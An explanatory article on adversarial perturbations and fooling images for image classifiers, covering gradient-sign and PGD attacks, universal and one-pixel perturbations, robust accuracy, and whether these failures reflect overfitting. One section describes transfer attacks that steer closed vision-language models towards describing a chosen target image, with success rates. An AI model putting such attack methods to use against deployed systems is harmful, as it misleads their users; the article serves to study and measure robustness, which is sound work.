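# Adversarial perturbations, fooling images and adversarial patches: whether they show overfitting or deeper limits of image classifiers

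## How an image classifier decides and what it means to generalise

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "ship". Most modern classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled photographs, and the good ones correctly classify most photographs they were not trained on. Yet Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that such a network will misclassify the same photographs after a change chosen to fool it, even one too small for people to notice. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of classifiers under attack, lists a standard network that gets 94.78% of ordinary test images right, but 0.0% when an attacker may shift every colour value by up to 8/255 of the full range.

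Researchers have since found that meaningless patterns and printed stickers also make classifiers fail, but they disagree about why. One possible cause is overfitting, which means learning chance patterns in the training set along with its real regularities. Other possible causes are more fundamental and involve how classifiers turn pixels into answers.

### From pixels to class scores

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale picture has one brightness value per pixel, and a colour picture has three, for red, green and blue. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers often rescale to run from 0 to 1. Three collections of images come up again and again in this field:

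- MNIST holds 70,000 handwritten digits in greyscale, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each is 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 numbers.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, among them airplanes, cats, frogs and trucks. Each is 32 × 32 pixels with three colours, or 3,072 numbers.
- ImageNet holds more than 14 million photographs. Most work uses a subset with 1,000 classes, and a typical network takes in each photograph at 224 × 224 pixels with three colours, or 150,528 numbers.

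Each image is then a point in a space with 784, 3,072 or 150,528 dimensions. Training images occupy almost none of that space. As Dive into Deep Learning's *Model Selection, Underfitting, and Overfitting* points out, there are 256 to the power 784 possible greyscale images of MNIST's size, far more than atoms in the universe. A classifier cannot store an answer for each, so it has to apply a rule.

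The simplest rule is a weighted sum. Farhadi and Pratt (2025) work through an example in a university lecture, using an image of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The class "cat" has the weights 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and a constant of 1.1. Multiplying each pixel by its weight, then adding the results and the constant, gives cat a score of −96.8. The weights for "dog" give 437.9, so dog scores higher than cat. The points where the top two scores tie form the decision boundary, the surface at which the predicted class changes. With weighted sums alone, this boundary consists of flat pieces.

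A deep network adds layers between the pixels and the scores. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In a convolutional network, the usual design for images through the 2010s, each unit takes input from one small patch, and the units share the same weights across patches. The last layer computes one weighted sum for each class. The non-linear steps allow the boundary between classes in pixel space to bend. AlexNet, which made this approach famous in 2012, has about 60 million adjustable numbers.

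### Confidence, loss and gradient

Scores can be any size and can be negative. To turn them into something that looks like probabilities, most classifiers apply the softmax function: raise e to the power of each score, then divide each result by the total. In symbols, the probability of class j is

p_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_K)),

where s_1 to s_K are the scores of the K classes. The online textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* takes scores of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. The exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, which add up to about 13.09, and the probabilities come out at 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. When people report that a network is "69% confident" of a chicken, this is normally the number they mean.

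Training adjusts the weights to minimise a quantity called the loss. For one image, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct class. If the picture shows a chicken, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If it shows a dog, the loss is −log 0.10, or 2.30, so a confident mistake produces a large loss.

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight. Each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up a little and the others stayed put. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all of them by working from the scores back through the layers. The training program then moves each weight a small step against its slope,

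new weight = old weight − step size × slope,

and repeats this over many batches of images. Slopes with respect to the scores have a very simple form: the predicted probabilities minus the right answer, where the right answer is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. For the chicken picture they are 0.21, −0.31 and 0.10. A step against them raises the chicken score and lowers the other two.

The loss keeps falling after the classifier gets the answer right. For example, doubling all three scores leaves chicken in first place but raises its probability from 69% to 90%. If some setting of the weights classifies every training image correctly, scaling those weights up keeps reducing the loss. The probabilities move towards 0 and 1, but the decision boundary stays where it was. High confidence may therefore reflect only large weights.

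The same chain of derivatives can also give the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, with the weights held fixed. Suppose one pixel enters the cat, chicken and dog scores with weights of 0.5, −1.0 and 0.2. Its slope is then 0.21 × 0.5 + (−0.31) × (−1.0) + 0.10 × 0.2, or about 0.44. Brightening it by 0.1 raises the loss from 0.37 to about 0.42 and cuts the chicken's probability from 69% to 66%. Many attacks change pixels in small steps along these slopes until a wrong class has the highest score, as a lecture from the University of Oslo (2021) explains.

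### Measuring the size of a change

Researchers mostly use one of two norms to measure whether a change to an image is small. If the values of a three-pixel image change from 0.20, 0.50 and 0.90 to 0.23, 0.46 and 0.90, the differences are 0.03, −0.04 and 0.

The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Here it is √(0.0009 + 0.0016 + 0) = 0.05. The L-infinity norm is the largest single difference, ignoring sign, which is 0.04. If all three pixels rise by 0.04 instead, the L-infinity norm is still 0.04, but the L2 norm grows to about 0.07. An L-infinity limit therefore lets an attacker change every pixel slightly, while an L2 limit makes the attacker choose between a slight change everywhere and a larger change in a few places.

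The limit is called the perturbation budget, often written epsilon. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose, uses results at the usual budgets, which are 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet. Figures under different norms are not directly comparable. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces an L2 distance of about 1.7, more than three times the L2 budget for the same images. Distances in older papers also need some conversion. Szegedy and colleagues divide the L2 distance by the square root of the number of pixels, so their "distortion" of 0.06 on an MNIST digit is an L2 distance of about 1.7.

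### Training error, test error and overfitting

The training error of a classifier is the share of its training images that it gets wrong. Users care more about the generalisation error, which is its error on new images from the same source. Nobody can compute this exactly because the supply of new images is endless, so researchers estimate it with the test error, the classifier's error on a test set of randomly selected labelled images that they keep out of training. The estimate is sound if the training and test images are drawn independently from the same distribution, which Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* calls the IID assumption.

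A model overfits when it fits its training sample more closely than it fits the distribution behind the sample. This can happen even with a fair coin. In one of the textbook's examples, six tosses give two heads and four tails. Always guessing tails is wrong on a third of those tosses, but it will be wrong on half of all future ones. The difference is due to chance, and it shrinks as the sample grows.

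On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues measured a training error of 6.7% and a test error of 7.4% for a classifier built on weighted sums alone. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units each had a training error of 0% and a test error of 1.64%. The network had a wider gap between training and test error but was still much the better classifier, so some overfitting is compatible with very good results.

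Regularisation is any method that reduces overfitting. Weight decay adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. Early stopping ends training when the error on held-out images stops improving, and dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. Too much regularisation does harm. Extreme weight decay removed the gap between training and test error in the weighted-sum classifier of Szegedy and colleagues, but it also removed much of the accuracy, leaving a training error of 21.2% and a test error of 20%.

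A low training error is weak evidence that a deep network has found a real pattern, because deep networks can fit a large training set perfectly even when the labels are random. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* notes that weight decay at its usual strength does not prevent this. The network therefore has to be tested on held-out images. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh define a model as overfitting if some other model has a higher training error but a lower test error, which can happen even when the gap between the first model's training and test errors is small. The slides add that people who use the word "overfitting" usually just mean that this gap is large.

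### Failing on a different kind of image

A classifier can do well on its test set and still have learnt the wrong rule. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) demonstrates this with a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In both the training and the test pictures, the position of the shape predicted its class. A standard network learnt to classify by position, and no test on pictures of the same kind could have revealed this, because position, shape and the number of white pixels all gave the right answers.

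An example with invented numbers shows how this fault differs from overfitting. Suppose classifier A has memorised many individual training pictures, while classifier B classifies by position.

| | Error on training pictures | Error on new pictures of the same kind | Error on pictures with the shapes placed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A (memorises) | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Classifier B (goes by position) | 2% | 2% | 50% |

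Classifier A overfits. Classifier B's training and test errors match, so it is not overfitting, but it does no better than chance once the shapes move. This is poor generalisation in the broad sense of failing on inputs unlike the training data.

A and B also need different remedies. More pictures of the same kind would help A but not B, because each of them fits the rule that B already has. Favouring simple rules, the usual remedy for overfitting, can even make B's fault more likely. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), a paper on language models, defines a shortcut as a rule that is shorter than the intended one but agrees with it on all the training data. A learner that favours short rules will tend to choose the shortcut.

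This kind of failure is common outside the laboratory. For example, a face recognition system trained only on university students is unlikely to work well in a nursing home. In their tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter treat this as a limitation of the whole framework, because researchers score a model by its mistakes in testing and people then use it on images from other distributions.

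An image that an attacker has altered breaks the IID assumption because the attacker chose it rather than drawing it at random. A low test error therefore gives no guarantee about how the classifier performs on such images. Saying that a classifier "generalises poorly" to them, in the wide sense, adds little to saying that it fails on them. The claim that it fails because it overfits is much stronger, and evidence can count against it.

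### What softmax confidence leaves out

Softmax does not guarantee lower confidence on strange images, because its probabilities always add up to 1 over the listed classes. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) gives the example of a network trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a cactus and has to divide the whole 100% between cat and dog. If a picture contains both a cat and a dog, the output may be 50% for each, which looks like doubt even if the network has detected both animals clearly.

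Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves its output unchanged. If a classifier trained on cats and dogs gives a picture of a cactus low scores for both, −4 for cat and −9 for dog, softmax still returns 99.3% for cat. With a third option, "neither", whose score is fixed at 0, the same two scores would give 98.2% for "neither" and 1.8% for cat. However, that option cannot simply be added after training. The training loss also depends only on differences between scores, so training on cats and dogs alone does not determine what a score of −4 means.

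Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, distinguish uncertainty about ambiguous images from uncertainty about images unlike the training data. A softmax layer can learn to give lower confidence for a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, because the training data contain overlapping cases. But nothing in the layer itself lowers its confidence when a network trained on digits receives a picture of clothing. They cite a 2019 proof that, for a common type of network, multiplying an image's pixel values by a large enough number can push the confidence arbitrarily close to 100%, though the resulting values may be outside the range of any real picture.

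In practice, softmax confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar images better than this suggests. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) reported average top probabilities above 75% in tests with unfamiliar images and noise. Those probabilities are too high to take literally, but they differ enough from the ones on familiar images for a detector to tell the two apart. Pearce and colleagues put the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a lower confidence than a random familiar one at 75% to 99%, depending on the dataset and the network, compared with 50% for guessing.

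Their explanation is that the later layers respond to the patterns that distinguish the training classes. An unfamiliar image seldom contains those patterns in the usual combinations, so it tends to produce weaker activity in the last layer and smaller differences between scores. The arrangement of the final weights also matters. They froze those weights in various positions and trained the rest of a small network on three kinds of digit. Every version reached about 99.5% accuracy on test digits, but the versions differed widely in how well their confidence distinguished pictures of clothing from digits.

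Newer methods build on the same regularities. *Explorations of the Softmax Space* (2025) compares each output with the average output for correct predictions of each class, and returns "unknown" if the distance is too great. Pearce and colleagues limit their conclusions to unfamiliar images that nobody designed to mislead the network. An attacker can search directly for an image that the network misclassifies with high confidence.

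## Small perturbations that change the label

An adversarial example is a correctly classified image with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes the classifier put it in a wrong class.

### The smallest change that works

Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term, wrote the search as an optimisation problem. Let x be an image with m values between 0 and 1, let f(x) be the class that the classifier assigns to it, and let l be some other class. The task is to find the change r that

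minimises ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m.

The first condition requires the classifier to give the chosen wrong answer. The second keeps every value within the range of a real picture.

A classifier with four pixels and two classes is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose it computes the score

z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 2x₄

and answers "cat" if z is positive and "dog" if z is negative. The image (0.6, 0.2, 0.5, 0.3) has a score of 0.5, so it is a cat. The shortest path to the decision boundary changes each pixel in proportion to its weight, by −0.056, +0.083, −0.028 and +0.056. That change has an L2 norm of 0.118, and anything slightly longer in the same direction produces "dog".

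The boundary of a deep network bends, and in general nobody can compute the closest point on it exactly. Szegedy and colleagues therefore settled for an approximation. They minimised

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

over valid images, using a standard optimisation algorithm called L-BFGS. The loss here is the one for the wrong class l, and the number c sets how heavily the size of the change counts. They then searched for a value of c at which the result was both small and in class l. This procedure finds a small change that works, but it does not prove that no smaller one exists.

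This attack is targeted, meaning that it aims for a particular wrong class. An untargeted attack is easier because it succeeds with any wrong class. On ImageNet, 999 wrong classes would count as success instead of one.

Szegedy and colleagues used the method to alter randomly chosen photographs so that AlexNet labelled them as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, a typical change of about 1.7 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. They also attacked a car detector built on a network with about a billion parameters, which had learnt from unlabelled YouTube images, and it no longer recognised the cars in the altered images. They found such a change for every image they tried on every network they studied.

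On MNIST, reducing accuracy on the training images to 0% took average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with two hidden layers each. The largest average distortion for any model was 0.14, for a heavily regularised linear classifier that already misclassified a fifth of the unaltered test digits.

### Noise, blur and changes of content

Random noise does far less damage. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel by an independent random amount, to the same digits. At a standard deviation of 0.3, several times the size of the adversarial changes, none of their three models with hidden layers misclassified more than 5% of the digits. At a standard deviation of 1, people could hardly read the digits, yet accuracy was still 51%.

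*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a reason for the difference. Noise that averages zero has an expected effect of zero on any weighted sum of the pixels, because its upward and downward pushes tend to cancel. An attacker chooses the direction of every push so that their effects add up. This also helps to explain why ordinary testing did not reveal the problem. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples may lie near virtually every test image and still be so improbable that a test set almost never contains one. They compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which are everywhere on the number line although a number picked at random is almost never rational.

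Corruptions such as blur also differ from adversarial perturbations, because they degrade a picture without aiming at an error. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering Defense*, tested both on a classifier built on DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model from Meta. It classified 94.89% of ordinary photographs correctly and 90.83% of blurred ones. When an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 3/255, accuracy fell to 0.00%. Blurring the attacked photographs raised it to 88.60%, so this attack relied on fine detail that blur removes. With a different attack, designed to survive image processing, accuracy after blurring was 69.72%.

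RobustBench scores corruptions separately from attacks because the two kinds of failure are different. Good results on one do not carry over to the other. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models on random perturbations, corruptions, artistic renderings, pasted objects and visible geometric masks. The largest DINOv2 model did best. On average, these changes caused errors on only 10.3% of the images it had originally classified correctly. Belousov and colleagues used a smaller DINOv2 model, but size alone is unlikely to explain the wide gap between 10.3% and a complete collapse.

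A third kind of change alters what the picture shows. If someone adds strokes to a 3 until it becomes an 8, the correct label is 8. The formal definition doesn't test for this but assumes that a change with a small norm leaves the content alone, and researchers limit the size of the change to make that assumption reasonable. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed changes of 0.25 on MNIST, a quarter of the full range, on the grounds that each pixel is essentially ink or no ink and people can still read the digits easily. The assumption can fail, as in work on CIFAR-10 cited by Zimmerli and colleagues, where some of the attacked images also fooled people. A classifier counted as failing on those images has not clearly made a mistake.

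Two pictures can also look alike when the norm of their difference is large. Moving a photograph sideways by a few pixels changes most of its pixel values, often by a lot, without changing what anyone sees in it. Requiring a small norm is therefore a convenient way to guarantee that two pictures look alike, but it excludes many other pairs that do.

### One step along the gradient

Searching for the smallest change takes many optimisation steps for each image. Goodfellow and colleagues reversed the problem. They fixed the size of the change in advance and asked which change of that size would raise the loss the most. Their answer, the fast gradient sign method, needs only one pass of backpropagation:

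η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

Here J is the loss, θ is the network's weights, y is the correct class and ε is the maximum size of the perturbation in the L-infinity norm. The gradient ∇ₓJ lists the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel. The sign function replaces each positive slope with +1 and each negative slope with −1, so every pixel changes by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss.

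The four-pixel classifier shows how one step works. With two classes, softmax turns the score of 0.5 into a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or 62%, for "cat". The loss is 0.47, and its slopes with respect to the four pixels are −0.76, +1.13, −0.38 and +0.76. The signs are −, +, − and +. With ε = 0.1, the image changes as follows:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
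| Original image | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | cat (62%) |
| After one gradient sign step | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.3 | dog (57%) |
| All pixels brightened by 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | cat (57%) |

Brightening the whole picture uses the same budget, but the effects of the four pixels partly cancel. In the gradient sign step they all add up, and the score falls by 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 1 + 2) = 0.8. For a classifier like this one, no other change within the budget lowers the score more. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the step on a weighted-sum classifier that told 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

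For a deep network the step is only an approximation, because the slopes change as the pixel values change. It still works well, which Goodfellow and colleagues attributed to networks behaving almost linearly. In their best-known example, GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a photograph of a panda correctly with 57.7% confidence. After a step with ε = 0.007, it labelled the image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. On GoogLeNet's scale for pixel values, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can record.

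They also measured the method on whole test sets. The maxout networks they tested use units that output the largest of several weighted sums.

| Classifier | Test images | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

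The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 applies to images rescaled so that their values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so it does not equal 0.1 of the full brightness range. All three classifiers gave their wrong answers high confidence, and the two deeper ones gave higher confidence than the simple one.

### Many small steps

An attacker can usually do better by taking several shorter steps and recalculating the slopes each time. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats

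x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x_t, y))),

where x_t is the image after t steps and α is the step size. The projection Π pulls any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to that limit, and also keeps it between 0 and 1. Despite the name, the untargeted version climbs the loss. A targeted version moves down the loss for the chosen wrong class instead.

In the earlier four-pixel example, with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04, the second pixel starts at 0.20 and moves to 0.24, then 0.28. A third step would take it to 0.32, so the projection sets it to its limit of 0.30. The other pixels also stop at their limits, and the result is the same image that a single step of 0.1 produced. Smaller steps gain nothing here because the signs of the slopes never change in a weighted sum. In a deep network the signs do change as the image changes, so a single large step can overshoot or continue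 in a direction that no longer helps.

PGD can lower accuracy much more than a single gradient sign step. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) reports tests of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, with a fairly large budget of 0.1. Accuracy fell from 81.48% to 17.09% under one gradient sign step, and to 2.00% under ten PGD steps of 0.01. The difference is smaller when the budget is very small. In *Evasion Attacks* (2026), an MNIST classifier with 98.63% accuracy on ordinary digits still got 97.58% right under PGD at ε = 0.02, almost the same as under the one-step method, but PGD lowered accuracy more than that method at larger budgets.

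### One change for every image, and changes to one pixel

The attacks described so far use a perturbation tailored to each image and spread over all the pixels. Researchers have taken both choices to an extreme.

In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2016) looked for a single perturbation that would change the predicted class of most images. Their procedure goes through a sample of photographs one at a time. If the current perturbation fails on a photograph, it finds the smallest extra change that would push the photograph across the decision boundary, adds that change to the perturbation and cuts the total back to a size limit. With a limit of 10/255 per pixel value, the perturbations changed the predicted class of about 78% to 94% of new ImageNet photographs, depending on the network. An attacker with such a perturbation does not need to see the image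 in advance.

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, limited how many pixels could change but not how much each could change. They started with many random combinations of a position and a colour, mixed them to make new ones, and kept those that worked best. This method needs only the network's output probabilities, not its gradients. Changing one pixel could move about two-thirds of CIFAR-10 test images into at least one wrong class. It worked on only about 16% of ImageNet photographs, where a single pixel is a much smaller part of the picture. A viewer can often spot the altered pixel, so the change is small only in the sense that almost all of the picture stays the same.

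### Robust accuracy

Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share for which the model gives the correct class under every change within the budget:

f(x + δ) = y for all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The change δ = 0 is among those allowed, so robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy.

Nobody can check every possible change to an image. At a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 whole-number levels, so there are up to 17^3,072 different pictures. Researchers run a strong attack and count the images on which it fails. This count is an upper bound on the number of images that withstand every allowed change, because a better attack might succeed on some of them. *VanillaBench* and RobustBench both use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes both white-box attacks, which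 use the model's weights, and black-box attacks, which do not.

A model's robust accuracy depends on the attack used to test it. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a vision transformer trained to resist attacks had a robust accuracy of 52.2% under 100 steps of PGD and 49.7% under AutoAttack, on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. AutoAttack can also miss weaknesses. RobustBench lists a defended CIFAR-10 model that scored 18.50% under AutoAttack but only 7.40% after researchers tried additional attacks.

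Some papers report the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that an attack turns into errors. If a model has a standard accuracy of 90% and an attack succeeds on half of the images the model classified correctly, its robust accuracy under that attack is 45%.

### How undefended models fare today

Image classifiers have become much more accurate since AlexNet, but without special training, small perturbations still defeat them almost every time. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025), a vision transformer classifies 97.88% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, but its accuracy falls to near zero under most of the attacks. The DINOv2 model that Belousov and colleagues attacked also failed at tasks other than classification. Under the same budget, its average precision at retrieving matching photographs fell from 84.46% to 0.46%, and its average error in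 estimating depth rose more than elevenfold.

CLIP works differently from the classifiers described so far. It learns from pairs of images and captions, and it classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat". It therefore needs no fixed list of classes during training. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, attacked an undefended CLIP model with ten steps of PGD at a budget of 1/255, a single brightness step:

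| Test images | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.69% | 1.15% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 85.66% | 14.67% |
| OxfordPets (cat and dog breeds) | 87.44% | 1.04% |
| StanfordCars (car models) | 52.02% | 0.02% |

CLIP's accuracy held up best on Caltech101, but even there the perturbations made it misclassify most of the images it had previously got right. On the pet images, where it was slightly more accurate on ordinary photographs, it got almost none right after perturbation. High standard accuracy therefore did not predict how well the model would resist perturbations.

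Vision-language models, which answer in sentences, usually pass the picture through an encoder of this kind and then pass the encoder's output to a language model. Belousov and colleagues attacked the encoder of PaliGemma, an open model from Google, at a budget of 3/255. They pushed the encoder's output away from its output for the original picture, without using the question. Accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 77.12% to 51.79% under PGD, and to 32.70% under their strongest attack. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell less, from 95.94% to 82.44% under PGD, but random guessing would get about half of those right. An attack designed around a particular question might lower accuracy further.

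Companies don't release the weights of the leading commercial models, so an attacker has to build the perturbation on other models and hope that it also works on the commercial ones. The usual method is to alter the picture until several open encoders represent it much like a chosen target image. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows the effect on a photograph of a panda, with a dog as the target. GPT-5, Gemini and Claude all described a dog when shown the altered photograph.

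Larger tests show that such cases are common. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked each model to caption the attacked picture and the target. An attack counted as a success if another language model rated the two captions' similarity at 0.5 or more out of 1. With 1,000 pairs of images and a budget of 16/255, the success rate was 61.4% on GPT-5.6 Sol, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) used a different attack at the same budget on newer models. Their success rates were 36.8% on GPT-6.1 Sol, 72.1% on Claude Opus 5.5 and 50.7% on Gemini 4 Argon.

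The lower figures are weak evidence that the newer models are more robust, because the two groups used different attacks, images and judges. The attack alone can make a difference of that size. On GPT-5.6 Sol, Jia and colleagues' attack succeeded on 61.4% of image pairs, while an earlier method succeeded on 31.5% of the same pairs. Even when an attack fails, the model's caption may still be wrong, because it may describe something that is in neither picture.

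The budget in these tests is also four times the usual one for ImageNet classifiers. Shahgir and colleagues tried a simpler version of their attack on six open vision-language models at two budgets. It succeeded on 69.0% of image pairs at 16/255, but only 25.4% at 8/255. Steering an unseen model towards a chosen description with a change this small is still difficult, though far smaller changes can make a model with known weights misclassify a photograph.

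## Unrecognisable images classed with high confidence

A fooling image is one that people cannot recognise but a classifier assigns to a class with high confidence. It may look like television static or a wallpaper pattern, while the classifier labels it "lion" or "starfish" with at least 99% confidence.

No perturbation budget applies to a fooling image because, unlike an adversarial example, it is not an altered version of a correctly classified photograph. None of the 1,000 ImageNet classes is correct for an image of static, so the classifier's error is its high confidence, whichever class it ranks first. The best available output would be a probability of about 0.1% for every class.

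### Three ways to make a fooling image

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, coined the term "fooling images" and made them in three ways. They attacked LeNet, a small convolutional network with a 0.94% error rate on MNIST, and a version of AlexNet with a 42.6% error rate on ImageNet.

Two of the methods use an evolutionary algorithm, which needs only the network's output probabilities. The algorithm stores the best image so far for each class. At each step it copies one of these images, changes the copy at random and runs it through the network. The copy replaces the stored image for any class for which it gets a higher probability.

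In the first method, the algorithm changes pixels directly. Every pixel starts with random values, and each value initially has a 10% chance of changing. The resulting images look like static.

The second method evolves a formula for the whole picture, in the form of a small network that takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour. This compositional pattern-producing network combines functions such as sine waves and bell curves, so it tends to draw repeated and symmetrical shapes. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had already bred recognisable pictures with such networks by selecting the ones they liked, and Nguyen and colleagues had hoped to get recognisable pictures too.

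The third method, gradient ascent, uses the network's weights. It starts from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise and adjusts the pixels in the direction that raises the chosen class's probability until it reaches 99.99%. This resembles a targeted attack with no limit on the size of the change.

### Results on digits and photographs

On MNIST, images evolved pixel by pixel reached 99.99% confidence for every digit within 50 generations, and images evolved as regular patterns reached it after only a few. None of the images looked like handwritten digits.

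AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations, images evolved pixel by pixel had a median confidence of 21.59% across the classes, and they reached 99% for only 45 classes. Regular patterns reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence on real photographs that it classified correctly was 86.7%, so a threshold high enough to reject half of the patterns would have rejected more than half of those photographs.

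Many of the patterns contained features typical of their class, such as orange on blue for a starfish or red stitching on white for a baseball. People who know the label can often see why the image received it. In many images, removing some copies of a repeated element lowered the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues inferred that the networks learn local features more than the overall structure of objects, since a network that had learned the structure of a fox should be less confident when a picture contains many pairs of fox ears.

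The patterns also transferred between networks. For two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights, 64.4% of the patterns evolved on one got the same label from the other, but only 6.1% of the patterns got the same label with at least 99% confidence from both. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, about 19% of the patterns got the same label, far above the 0.1% expected by chance with 1,000 classes.

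### Whether a larger training set prevents fooling

Nguyen and colleagues first suspected that LeNet had overfitted because MNIST has only 60,000 training images, so they repeated the experiment on AlexNet, which was trained on 1.3 million ImageNet images. AlexNet's low confidence in images evolved pixel by pixel fitted this explanation, but its high confidence in regular patterns did not. The comparison is rough because ImageNet has larger pictures and 100 times as many classes as MNIST, and AlexNet is a much larger network than LeNet.

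In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the 2014 work on AlexNet with the original settings and got similar results, with a median confidence of 25.89% for evolved pixels and 90.81% for regular patterns. When they gave the pixel search 50,000 tries per class instead of 8,000, its median rose to 99.91%. The low figure from 2014 therefore came largely from stopping the search early, and a longer search overcame any protection the larger dataset gave.

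In the 2014 experiment, confidence was lowest for about 130 classes, mostly breeds of dogs and cats. Nguyen and colleagues offered two explanations. ImageNet has many more pictures of these animals than of most other things, so the network may overfit them less. Alternatively, the breeds may compete in the softmax. A pattern for "Japanese spaniel" has to score high for that breed and low for the similar Blenheim spaniel. If the two tie, neither can get more than 50%.

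More training pictures should make a network harder to fool if the first explanation is right, and more classes should if the second is, though both could be true. Adding up the probabilities of all the dog breeds for each pattern would help to tell the explanations apart. A high total would mean that the network still classified the pattern as a dog with high confidence and that only the breed was uncertain.

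### Training on fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues tried to make MNIST networks harder to fool by adding a class for fooling images and retraining repeatedly. They evolved new patterns against each retrained network and added them to the extra class. Median confidence in the new patterns fell to 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh, but recovered each time. It was 99.15% for the fifteenth, although fooling images by then made up about a quarter of the training set.

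On ImageNet, one round of retraining with an added class for fooling images cut the network's median confidence in such images from 88.1% to 11.7%. The added class had 9,000 images, about seven times as many as an ordinary class, and retraining with a smaller share of fooling images did not prevent fooling. The retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures in the fooling class. It had learnt to recognise the pattern generator's style, which is easier to tell from photographs than from digits.

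Gupta and colleagues found that retraining helped less. AlexNet's median for regular patterns fell only from 90.81% to 83.97%, and ResNet-50's rose from 51.62% to 60.05%. But they retrained only the last layer, so the network could reweight its existing features but not learn new ones. Retraining helped a lot only against evolved pixels on ResNet-50, where the median fell from 79.51% to 2.60%.

### Random noise and the rubbish class

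Some classifiers label noise with high confidence even when nobody has optimised it to fool them. Goodfellow and colleagues use the term "rubbish class" for inputs that a person would not put in any of the available classes. They fed 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise to classifiers trained on MNIST and counted an error whenever any digit got a probability above 50%.

| Classifier | Errors on noise | Average confidence when wrong |
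|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with a separate yes-or-no output per digit | 68% | 87.9% |
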